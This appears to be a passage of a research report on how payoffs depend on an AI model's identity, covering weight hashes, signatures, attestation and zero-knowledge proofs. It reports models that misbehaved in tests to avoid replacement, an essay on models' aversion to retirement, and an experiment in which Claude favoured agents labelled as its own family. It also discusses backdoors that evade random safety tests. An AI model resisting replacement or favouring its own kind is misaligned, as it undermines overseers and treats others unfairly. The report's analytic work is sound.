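Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the weights of five models unchanged and varying only the system prompt, which was a single space, a short sentence or a longer customer-service text. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the single space was enough to trigger that result for three of the five models. The test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported a different model in 8 cases, and the tool-choice test in only one. This is a practical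 problem because 44 percent of 75 services on OpenRouter departed from the developer's official message format, some by adding hidden prompts.

These are false alarms only if the counterparty wants to know which weights are running. Both text tests check whether the service behaves like the trusted copy, so a negative result is correct when a prompt has changed the service's answers.

Output tests can also miss a change in the weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions. Their accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing.

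| Change to the service | Check of the weight hash | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, packaged differently | Fails | Passes |
| Added system prompt | Passes, unless the evidence covers prompts | Often fails |
| Quantized weights | Fails | May pass |
| Another developer's model | Fails | Usually fails |

A test that tolerates more honest variation may miss more substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid this by finding the temperature that best fits all of a service's answers together, then counting the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the claimed model. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent. When another model supplied a tenth of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older text tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected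 none of the main substitutions at that rate in the short-answer trials.

A customer who has both an attested root hash and an output test can use one to interpret the other. If the hash matches but the output test fails, the cause is more likely to be a prompt, a setting or the serving software than different weights.

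## How often real payoffs depend on identity

Nobody seems to have counted how often customers, websites or governments check which model they are dealing with, or what happens when a check fails. Any estimate therefore has to rely on documentation, company announcements and a few incidents. The checks range from comparing hashes of exact files to looking at company names.

### Checks on exact files

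Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing, developed with the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A publisher hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Users can check the signature and compare the listed hashes with those of the files they downloaded. The list covers settings and other supporting files as well as the weights, so a change to any of them makes the check fail.

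NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. To check a signature, the user has to install a tool, download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and enter a command. If the check fails, the tool reports the failure and the user decides what to do. NVIDIA gives no figure for how many customers run the check.

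NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a simpler, automatic check. NIM, the company's software for running models, compares checksums, which are short values computed from the downloaded files. Both kinds of check compare a file with the one the user had already chosen, so they mostly catch damage and tampering, and rarely decide which of two honest programs gets used. A signature is also more flexible than a fixed hash, because the publisher can sign a new version and users can verify it with the same certificate.

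Payment depends more directly on exact files in COCOON, a network whose members earn cryptocurrency by running AI models on their graphics processors. Proxies pass clients' requests to the machines that run the models, called workers. A client connects only to a proxy whose attested software matches an allow-list of hashes, and the proxy checks each worker the same way. A worker running edited software gets no requests and therefore no pay, even if its answers would be identical.

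The allow-list also covers supported models. It is on a public blockchain, but COCOON's *Smart Contracts and Payment System* explains that the network's own team currently controls it. Proxies and workers run different software, and each accepts the other's hash, much like Howard's programs P and Q. Ordinary network code, not an AI model, checks the hashes.

A contest on Bittensor, another network that pays in cryptocurrency, penalizes exact copies. Distil's *How It Works* explains that entrants build small models to imitate a larger one. The closest imitation wins all the money, and the organizers blacklist any model whose weights have the same hash as an earlier entry. Two entrants with byte-identical files can therefore receive different payoffs, because only the later one is blacklisted.

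A copy with one bit changed would pass the hash check, but it would still face a behavioral test: it would have to beat the leader's score by more than 1 percent. When the leader's error was 0.0688, a challenger needed an error below 0.0688 × 0.99 = 0.0681. A slightly edited copy would score about 0.0688 and win nothing.

### Checks on a version

Developers who use a model through an API write its name into their code. The name may refer to one fixed version or to whichever version is newest, and choosing a fixed one is called pinning. *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, a guide for businesses from the consultancy gend.co, recommends pinning where the provider supports it.

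The provider's server matches the name to a model. According to Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, new customers lose access to an aging version first, while existing customers can keep using it until Anthropic retires it. After that, applications that still request the old version stop working until someone updates them.

Developers pin a version mainly because they have tested their application with it, so the name stands in for expected behavior.

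Regulators also approve particular versions. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* describes an MRI machine that runs a diagnostic model. The regulator has cleared one version of the model but trusts, without checking, that the hospital runs that version. Trzupek's company, DigiCert, sells a service that would compare the hash of the model on the machine with that of the cleared version. The machine would get the key to decrypt the model only if its evidence passed the check.

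A failed check could be dangerous if it shut down the model while a patient was in the scanner. Trzupek therefore suggests checking when the machine starts and between procedures, with a safe fallback if the check fails. Many hospital machines are also years old, and some lack the security chip that the usual method needs.

Clearance is also a proxy for behavior, since the regulator has evidence about how one version performs. But unlike a developer choosing a model, a hospital may not be free to switch to an equivalent version, even with strong proof that the two behave the same. Its permission still depends on which version it runs until the regulator clears the other one.

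### Rules for named crawlers and agents

Websites have long had separate rules for different crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that allows one company's crawler and disallows another's. Compliance is voluntary, so a site must block crawlers itself to enforce its rules. Crawlers traditionally identify themselves with a name in each request. As Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out, the site must either believe the name or check the sender's network address.

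A newer protocol, Web Bot Auth, lets crawlers and AI agents sign their requests. The operator publishes a key, and the site uses it to check the signature. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted a draft in September 2026. The standard isn't final, but companies already use it:

- OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel check signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.
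- Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests, and Google began signing some of its crawlers' requests in June, according to CHEQ, a company that sells protection against bots.
- The partners in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* include Browserbase, which provides web browsing for AI applications, and the developers of Goose, an open-source agent.

A crawler's identity, which these checks verify, can determine whether it gets a page free, pays for it or gets nothing. Crawlbase, which sells web-crawling services, notes that Cloudflare introduced signature checks on July 1, 2025, the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial of paid crawling.

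A signature identifies whoever holds the key, not the model. An operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep the same key, while two companies that run the same weights have different keys. A valid signature also doesn't indicate what the agent will do on the site.

Sites may still use the operator's name to predict behavior. For example, they might expect a search engine's crawler to bring visitors and an AI developer's crawler to bring none. But a site might also block a company because it is a competitor. In that case, better evidence about the crawler's behavior wouldn't change the site's decision.

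Registries of agents are less developed. Trzupek sees no standard way to identify an agent and find out who authorized it. DigiCert has proposed an "AI Agent Passport", a signed credential that would record an agent's owner, its permissions, its model's origin and the other agents it may deal with. An agent with such a credential could treat others differently according to who they are, but so far the passport is a specification that is not in common use.

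### Government bans on named models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order didn't require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

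Here a match led to a penalty instead of a reward. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, models with the same relevant ability received different treatment because of their names.

Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, and one demonstration can't show that the models behave alike in general. The government may also have known more than it told the company. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government hadn't explained the restrictions by the time it lifted them. The restrictions came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic itself as a supply chain risk, so the company's identity may have mattered as well as that of the models.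 Still, the government ended the ban after a review, which suggests it was at least partly concerned with what the models might do.

### Keeping a model for its own sake

Decisions about old models should give the clearest evidence of whether anyone values a model's identity itself, because newer models usually outperform them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model that is publicly released or in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

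Anthropic gives four reasons to worry about retiring models. The table gives an assessment of whether a different file with exactly the same behavior would address each one.

| Reason | Would an equivalent file do? |
|---|---|
| In tests, some models have misbehaved to avoid replacement | Only if the model accepted the new file as a continuation of itself |
| Some users value a particular model | Probably, unless they care about having the original |
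| Researchers want to study old models | Yes for studies of answers, not always for studies of the weights |
| Retirement might harm the model, if it has interests | Unclear, since nobody knows what such interests would attach to |

The commitment therefore combines both kinds of motive. Keeping the original file is also easy, whereas proving that another file behaves identically may be impossible, so even someone who cared only about behavior would probably keep the original.

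Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had asked for a place to share its "musings and reflections". In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic makes no such promise for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

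Anthropic gave these benefits to one named model, but chose it largely for its behavior. In the announcement, Anthropic praised the model's honesty, emotional sensitivity and playfulness, and mentioned its popularity with users. Another model with the same character might have received the same treatment.

Some users attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o also probably wanted its behavior more than its exact weights. OpenAI had restored the model to ChatGPT after an earlier retirement, partly because some paying users preferred it, and then withdrew it again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By then it accounted for only 0.1 percent of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to make their own replacements. These users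 were willing to accept an imitation, although they had no way to get the original weights.

The strongest case for valuing identity itself comes from people who, for the model's sake, object to its retirement. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, so retiring them is disrespectful. The essay opens with Claude Opus 4 describing its end as "not continued in a new form". This objection may still allow for some replacement, since a model that fears ending without a successor might accept one that behaves exactly as it does. Starlight is also concerned that retiring models will make future ones harder to align with human aims.

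### Better terms between AI agents

There seems to be no public record of a deployed AI agent giving another agent better terms because their weights match. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked alongside another agent that needed resources. The experiment varied both the model behind that agent and the name that Claude saw.

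When the researchers labeled GPT-5.5 as Opus 4.8, Claude gave it resources 51 percent of the time. When they labeled an actual copy of Opus 4.8 as GPT-5.5, Claude gave it resources only 15 percent of the time. The label had a significant effect, but the actual model did not. If Claude had decided by checking the weights, it would have favored the actual copy of Opus 4.8.

Claude seldom mentioned the label when explaining its choices. With agents labeled as Claude, it usually said that sharing was efficient, and with other agents, it usually said that keeping resources helped it focus on its task. It rated both models' capability at about 75 out of 100, so it didn't seem to think its own kind was more capable.

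Across seven kinds of task, Claude and Gemini treated models from their own families better on average, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Claude's favoritism was close to zero in two of the seven, and in another it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

Cassel and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. Something like this could happen unintentionally, because systems that combine several models often show the agents each other's model names, as Del Giudice and colleagues point out. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that developers' published instructions cover which agents a model should obey, but not how much weight to give another agent's answer when the two disagree.

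### A ranking without a census

Announcements are a poor guide to how common these checks are, because companies publicize a feature when they launch it, whether or not customers use it. Suppose publishers sign 80 percent of the models that people download, 5 percent of users check the signature, and 90 percent of those would reject a file that failed. The signature would then affect the outcome for only

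0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 3.6 percent

of downloads. These figures are invented, but the publisher's announcement would reveal only the first of them.

COCOON has the same problem. A developer writing on Habr found plenty of coverage of its launch but almost nothing about what it was like to use. It does have at least one large customer. CyberInsider reports that the messaging service Telegram uses it to summarize posts. Trzupek, who sells attestation, admits that vendors usually demonstrate it on new cloud machines, while their customers have old equipment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AICert, a tool for tracing how a model was trained, with a warning not to use it in production as of August 2025.

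The opposite error is also possible, because automatic checks almost always pass and so attract little attention, and companies may not publicize their private allow-lists. The ranking below is therefore a judgment based on limited evidence.

| Payoff depends on | How common | Main reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A model name in API code | Routine | Developers choose a model by name, though how many pin a fixed version is unknown |
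| A crawler's name | Routine | Sites have used such rules for years |
| A file's checksum | Routine | Software such as NIM checks it automatically |
| A version that a regulator has cleared | Probably routine for medical devices | Regulators clear fixed versions, but hospitals rarely have to prove which one is running |
| A signed agent request | Early | Large companies use it, but the standard is still a draft |
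| A publisher's signature on a model | Early | NVIDIA signs its models, but few users may check |
| An attested hash on an allow-list | Early | Working services exist, with little evidence of wide use |
| A government ban on a named model | Rare | The clearest case lasted 18 days |
| A promise to preserve particular weights | Rare | Anthropic's promise appears to be unusual |
| A hash match with a cleared medical model | Mostly on paper | DigiCert offers the check, but regulators still rely on trust |
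| Matching weights between two AI agents | No known deployed case | Experiments have tested labels and claims of similarity |

If this ranking is roughly right, payoffs often depend on a program's name or version but still rarely depend on its exact weights, except in file integrity checks. Most of the common checks are also proxies for expected behavior. An engineer choosing which program to release should therefore take identity checks seriously, but has little reason yet to plan for counterparts that behave like CliqueBot.

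## Proving a property of a model instead of its identity

Most common identity checks are a substitute for knowing how a program will behave, so a checker might do better to ask for evidence of the behavior itself. Security researchers proposed this for ordinary computers in 2004, in response to a new system for checking exactly which software a computer was running.

### Early objections to checking exact software

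The Trusted Computing Group, an alliance of technology companies, specified a security chip for personal computers. When a computer with this chip starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. The chip stores the hashes and can sign them for a remote party, such as a bank or a film distributor. Critics called this binary attestation because it identifies the exact program files, or binaries.

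Sadeghi and Stüble warned in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that requiring computers to prove exactly which software they run would let companies discriminate between software vendors. A film distributor can't examine every operating system at every patch level, so it would probably approve a few popular ones. Linux users would then lose access even if their machines protected films just as well. Many banks already supported only one operating system, and this kind of attestation would make it impossible to use the alternatives.

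The chip could also lock data so that it can be read only under one set of hashes. A security patch changes the hashes, so it could lock the owner out of their own files. A word processor's maker could use the same lock to stop rival programs from reading documents written in it.

Checkers would also have to know the hashes of every acceptable combination of programs. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues thought this manageable inside a company whose machines all have one of a few configurations, but not on open networks (*Property Attestation*, 2004). Chen, Landfermann and colleagues added that the number of configurations grows exponentially with patches and software versions (*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, 2006). Ten optional patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one program, and twenty allow more than a million.

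Chen and colleagues also pointed out that a known configuration doesn't necessarily have the security properties that the checker needs.

### Certifying the property

Both 2004 papers proposed that a machine should prove what its software does without revealing which software it runs. In the version that Chen and colleagues turned into a full protocol, this works in three steps:

1. A certifier examines a configuration and signs a statement that it has some property, such as keeping programs from reading each other's data.
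2. The chip signs the hashes of the machine's configuration, as in binary attestation.
3. The machine proves to the checker that its hashes match a certified configuration, without revealing which one.

A checker now treats a Linux machine and a Windows machine the same if the certifier has approved both. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that the certifier may have to keep its list of approved configurations secret. Otherwise, a checker that wanted to exclude Linux could accept only properties whose lists omit it.

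Poritz and colleagues use a separate program, a verification proxy, to match hashes to the properties they imply and report only those properties to the checker. The checker has to trust this proxy, so it verifies the proxy by binary attestation. This still requires an exact identity check, but only of one program with a few standard versions instead of everyone's software.

Somebody must still decide which configurations have the property. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is difficult and perhaps impossible in practice, and that even the film distributors couldn't state formally what they wanted. Chen and colleagues list three ways to do it: control the program while it runs, analyze its code, or rely on a third party, as their own protocol does. Code analysis can't settle every case, for the same reason that no program can recognize every program equivalent to itself.

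The certifier, rather than the checker, then has to keep up with patches, and checkers will refuse a patched program until the certifier has examined it.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

With an AI model, the certifier can replace some of its judgment with a measurement. A trusted execution environment can run a test on the model and sign the score together with the model's hash. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that signs four kinds of statement:

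- the make-up of the training data, such as the ratio of women to men
- which data and settings produced a model
- the model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set
- which model produced a given output from a given input

A customer can combine these statements by matching hashes. If one statement gives the model with hash h an accuracy of 81 percent, and another attributes today's answer to the model with hash h, the answer came from a model with that accuracy. The customer still needs an outside certifier to confirm that the test set was sensible.

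Laminator handled only small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a secure processor and graphics card. The table shows how much time the hashing and signing added to work already running on secure hardware.

| What the hardware attests | Laminator | PAL*M |
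|---|---|---|
| Training | At most 0.3% | At most 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.1% to 2% |
| A test score | At most 0.4% | 0.1% to 13% |
| A single answer | 40% to 3,955% | 84% to 198% |
| A session of 50 answers | Not tested | 4% to 13% |

Attesting a single answer is slow because the fixed overhead is large compared with the time needed to compute the answer. Laminator's smallest model produces an answer in under a millisecond, while the hardware takes about 29 milliseconds to sign it. For Llama-3.1-8B, hashing the inputs, including 15 GB of weights, takes about 27 seconds, but the system can do this once for a whole conversation.

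*Attestable Audits* deals with an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't train on them, and the developer wants to hide the weights. Both send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed result. Users later receive signed evidence that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

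The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because the secure hardware it used had no graphics card. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics card. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without it, and $0.12 on the graphics card. *Attestable Audits* reports a 21.7-fold overhead relative to the graphics card, but that figure matches the price ratio for the unprotected processor. The ratio for the secure environment is about 48. Compression also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. PAL*M's results suggest that newer hardware removes most of this overhead.

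### Proving that a guardrail ran

A developer can also prove a property of the software around a model, such as a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's inputs or outputs and can block them. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail in a trusted execution environment and load the developer's private agent behind it. The hardware signs the hash of the guardrail program, the user's message and the response. A user can then check that the response passed through this guardrail, while the developer can keep the agent secret or replace it.

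The secure environment made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38 percent slower. Renting a suitable machine cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, about 18 times as much. The checks caught every simulated attack, including ten attempts to change a line of the guardrail's code.

A guardrail can run correctly and still make mistakes. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe material, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source code and design an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

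The experiment also left the filter's identity unproven, because the attested program sent its text to Llama Guard through an outside API. The signature covered the code that made the request but not the filter's weights.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

All these systems require trust in the maker of the secure hardware. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by mathematically proving a statement about hidden weights, and anyone can check the proof later.

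The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), the commitment is a hash, and the proof covers the calculation of both the hash and the model's answers. A developer therefore can't publish the hash of one model and use another in the proof. A plain hash would let outsiders test whether a supposedly secret model is a copy of a public one, so a commitment meant to hide the model's identity also mixes in a secret random number.

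Next, the developer writes the claim as arithmetic constraints. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies its inputs, 3 and 4, by its weights, 2 and −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If z is the total and y is the output, the constraints are

z = 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4,

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z.

The equation in the second line allows only y = 0 or y = z, and the inequalities select the larger. Here z is 2, so y must be 2. In a real proof, the weights stay hidden and there are far more constraints. Solberg (2026) estimates in *Sable* that a proof for 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model involves about 600 billion intermediate values.

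Proof systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 gives 3, so a cheating developer could claim that the sum is 3. Solberg's system wraps around at 2,130,706,433, and extra constraints keep both sides of every equation below that limit.

The developer then turns the constraints into claims that certain polynomials are equal, because a few random checks can test such claims. Suppose a dishonest developer claims that (x + 1)² and x² + 1 are the same. They agree only when x is 0, so a checker who picks x at random from a billion values will miss the lie one time in a billion. With a much larger set of values, Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round of the proof, or about 1 in 10³¹.

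The developer's software derives the values by hashing everything in the proof so far, so no checker has to be present to pick them, and the developer can't learn them before settling on a claim. Random masks hide what the checked values would otherwise reveal about the weights.

Finally, the checker runs a short program on the commitment, the public inputs and the proof, and accepts or rejects the claim without seeing the weights.

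### A hidden model with 950 correct answers

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that hidden weights reach a stated score on public inputs. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a secret model answers at least 950 of 1,000 public test questions correctly. After committing to the weights, the developer proves that the committed model produced each answer. For question i, let cᵢ be 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The last constraint is

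c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀ ≥ 950.

The checker learns that this is true, but not which questions the model got wrong.

The proof makes the test result certain, but the model's accuracy on other questions is still an estimate. If the questions are a fair sample and the model got exactly 950 right, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0135,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The model's wider accuracy is then probably between 93.6 and 96.4 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions and roughly four times as much proving.

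Public questions may not be a fair test, since the developer can train on them. The developer can also test many models and publish a proof only for one that passes. A model with a true accuracy of 94 percent has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least 950 right. If a developer tries 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 percent. Drawing the questions at random after the developer has committed to a single model would prevent both problems.

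### Outputs, scores and training history

Many of the newer proof systems show that an output came from the committed model. Like attesting the root hash of private weights, this checks the model's identity without revealing it, and an edited model fails the check.

A proof of accuracy instead works for any committed model that reaches the required score. Proofs of group fairness work the same way. One measure Duddu and colleagues use is the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a given decision. If a lending model rejects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 34 of 100 from another, the gap is 4 percentage points, and the developer can prove that it is below 5 without revealing the model.

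Other proofs concern how a model was trained. *ZKPROV* (2025) is designed to prove facts about the origin of a model's training data without revealing the data, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a proof of training for language models.

Customers usually need two of these proofs together, because a developer could prove the accuracy of an excellent model and then serve a cheaper one. To prevent this, each answer needs its own proof, tied to the same commitment as the accuracy proof. The commitment then only links the test result to the service, so a developer with a different model can get the same treatment by proving the same score.

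### How long the proofs take

zkLLM (2024) is the best-known early system for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, where proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds.

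*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving. That estimate counts the full commitment and proving time for every token. Newer systems reuse one commitment to the weights and prove many tokens together. With one graphics card, Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them.

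Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the model's weights. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve processes text in windows of 1,024 tokens, at about 111 tokens per second on one graphics card.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One pass through the network | 388 s |
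| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | About 9 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest tested, 13 billion | A 512-token challenge about training | 131 s, plus time to commit |

Proving can be slow even for small models when it is done with general-purpose tools. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor. Much of the proving time goes to attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's layers separately, also identifies attention as the main bottleneck. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, one part of attention took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time.

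FlashProve's default proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after the window, which suits a multiple-choice test. If each of the 1,000 questions in the example filled its own window, the proofs would take about

1,000 × 1,024 / 111 = 9,200 seconds,

or two and a half hours on one graphics card. They would reveal each answer, which the example was meant to avoid, but the weights would stay hidden. A one-time proof of accuracy for a very large model is therefore practical now. Proving every answer of a busy service would still cost far more than producing the answers.

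Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 20,000 would expose a secret model completely, so the system is meant for public weights. FlashProve can produce at most 688,127 batches of proofs from one commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by using fresh masks in each proof for every value that depends on the weights. It stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters.

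These systems also don't prove statements about the original model file. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, which can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the developer has to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic and serve the converted version. On a standard set of texts, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Two other converted models stayed within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

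### What a valid proof can miss

A test covers a finite number of inputs. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a harmful answer, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3 percent, because

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A service that handles 10 million requests a day could then give 30,000 harmful answers daily.

Random tests are even weaker against a backdoor. If one request in a million contains the secret trigger, 1,000 random requests have a 0.1 percent chance of including one. A developer who chose the trigger can make it as rare as they like. The developer could then give a valid proof of an excellent safety score for a dangerous model, and outsiders couldn't search the secret weights for the backdoor.

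A proof also needs an exact definition of the property, such as "at least 950 answers match the key". "Honest" and "safe" have no such definition. Developers can prove that another model, such as Llama Guard, rated the answers as safe, but that model's mistakes then affect the result. The film distributors had the same difficulty in 2004.

Even an exact definition can leave out the property that matters. Duddu and colleagues note that attesting that a developer used a privacy-protecting training method does not show that the method or its implementation was correct.

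Like attestation, the proof may not cover prompts and tools. If the provider adds a system prompt after the test, the weights still match the commitment, but the score may no longer apply. The developer can prevent this by committing to the prompt as well.

Tools are harder to include in a proof. If a model looks up a bank balance, the proof can show that the model responded correctly to the figure it received, but not that the figure was right. Proofs of outputs can also have gaps. According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept an answer that the provider had cut short, while Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

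### Which proofs restore behavior-only fairness

We can test which of these proofs satisfy behavior-only fairness by swapping two units in one layer of a network, along with their connections. The swap changes the file and the commitment but, apart from rounding differences, leaves the model's answers the same.

| The payoff requires proof that | Does the edited model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| The output came from one particular committed model | No |
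| The model reached a given accuracy on a test | Yes |
| The model treated two groups alike on a test | Yes |
| The model came from a given training process | No, unless the proof also covers the edit |
| The output passed through a given guardrail | Yes, but an equivalent guardrail would not |

Proofs about a model's outputs satisfy behavior-only fairness, as do similarity scores based only on outputs. Proofs about training history do not, because two models trained on different data can behave identically.

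Whether that is a fault depends on why the checker asks about training. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* quotes a passage of the European Union's AI Act that calls for suitable training data, with attention to biases that could lead to discrimination. A regulator who wants to prevent discrimination is using the data as a sign of how the model will treat people, and might accept direct evidence about its decisions instead. But a publisher who objects to a model trained on stolen books is complaining about the training itself, so no proof about the model's answers would settle the complaint.

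Even an output test can favor some programs over others, because some programs' outputs take longer to prove. Solberg needed 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B but 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, a model of about the same size with an extra step in its design. If two models gave identical answers, one developer could still need longer to prove the same score because of the model's design. With a limit on proving time, that model might not qualify at all, just as a long comment could keep program B from getting cooperation when proof searches have a fixed limit.

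## Incentives to stay unchanged when trust depends on exact weights

A model that qualifies by its hash rather than by a proof of its accuracy stops qualifying after any edit to its weights, even one that improves it. Its developer therefore has to weigh each improvement against the effort of getting a new hash approved.

### When an update pays

Suppose a system earns 10 a month while its hash is on a customer's allow-list, and has 12 months of use left. If the developer leaves it alone, it earns 120. An update would add x a month, but the customer needs 4 months to review it and approves it with probability 0.9. If the system earns nothing during the review, and nothing afterward if the customer refuses, the update brings in on average

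0.9 × 8 × (10 + x) = 72 + 7.2x.

This exceeds 120 only if x is more than 48/7.2, or about 6.7, so the developer would do better to shelve an update that raised monthly earnings by half.

The threshold also depends on how long the system will stay in use. If it earns v a month for T more months, and the review takes w months and succeeds with probability p, the update pays only if

x > v × (T / (p(T − w)) − 1).

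To be worthwhile, the update has to add about 3.3 a month if the system has 24 months left and about 23 a month if it has 6, so the incentive to leave a system unchanged grows toward the end of its life.

Weights are easy to copy, however, so the developer can usually keep the old version running during the review and go back to it after a refusal. The average income is then

4 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 × (10 + x) + 0.1 × 8 × 10 = 120 + 7.2x.

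Any improvement now pays, apart from the cost of preparing and submitting it. The table adds the two cases in between.

| Old version earns during the review | Old version earns after a refusal | The update must add more than |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.7 |
| No | Yes | 5.6 |
| Yes | No | 1.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

Most of the loss comes from the wait, not from the risk of refusal.

Running the old version protects the developer's income, but if the update repairs a security flaw, the customer stays exposed for four months. The customer could remove the old hash as soon as the flaw becomes known, but this gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. A developer who reports the flaw and submits a repair that adds nothing to earnings can expect to earn 72, while one who says nothing earns 120 as long as nobody else finds the flaw.

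### Sealed data and validated modules

The strict case resembles sealed data, which a security chip unlocks only when the running software matches one set of hashes. Keeping a copy of the old software helps only partly, because the owner must switch back to it to read the data. An owner who knows the new hashes in advance can unlock the data under the old version and reseal it for the new one, but an urgent patch may leave no time for that. The early warnings about sealing were about a design, so they don't show how many owners lost data or put off a patch.

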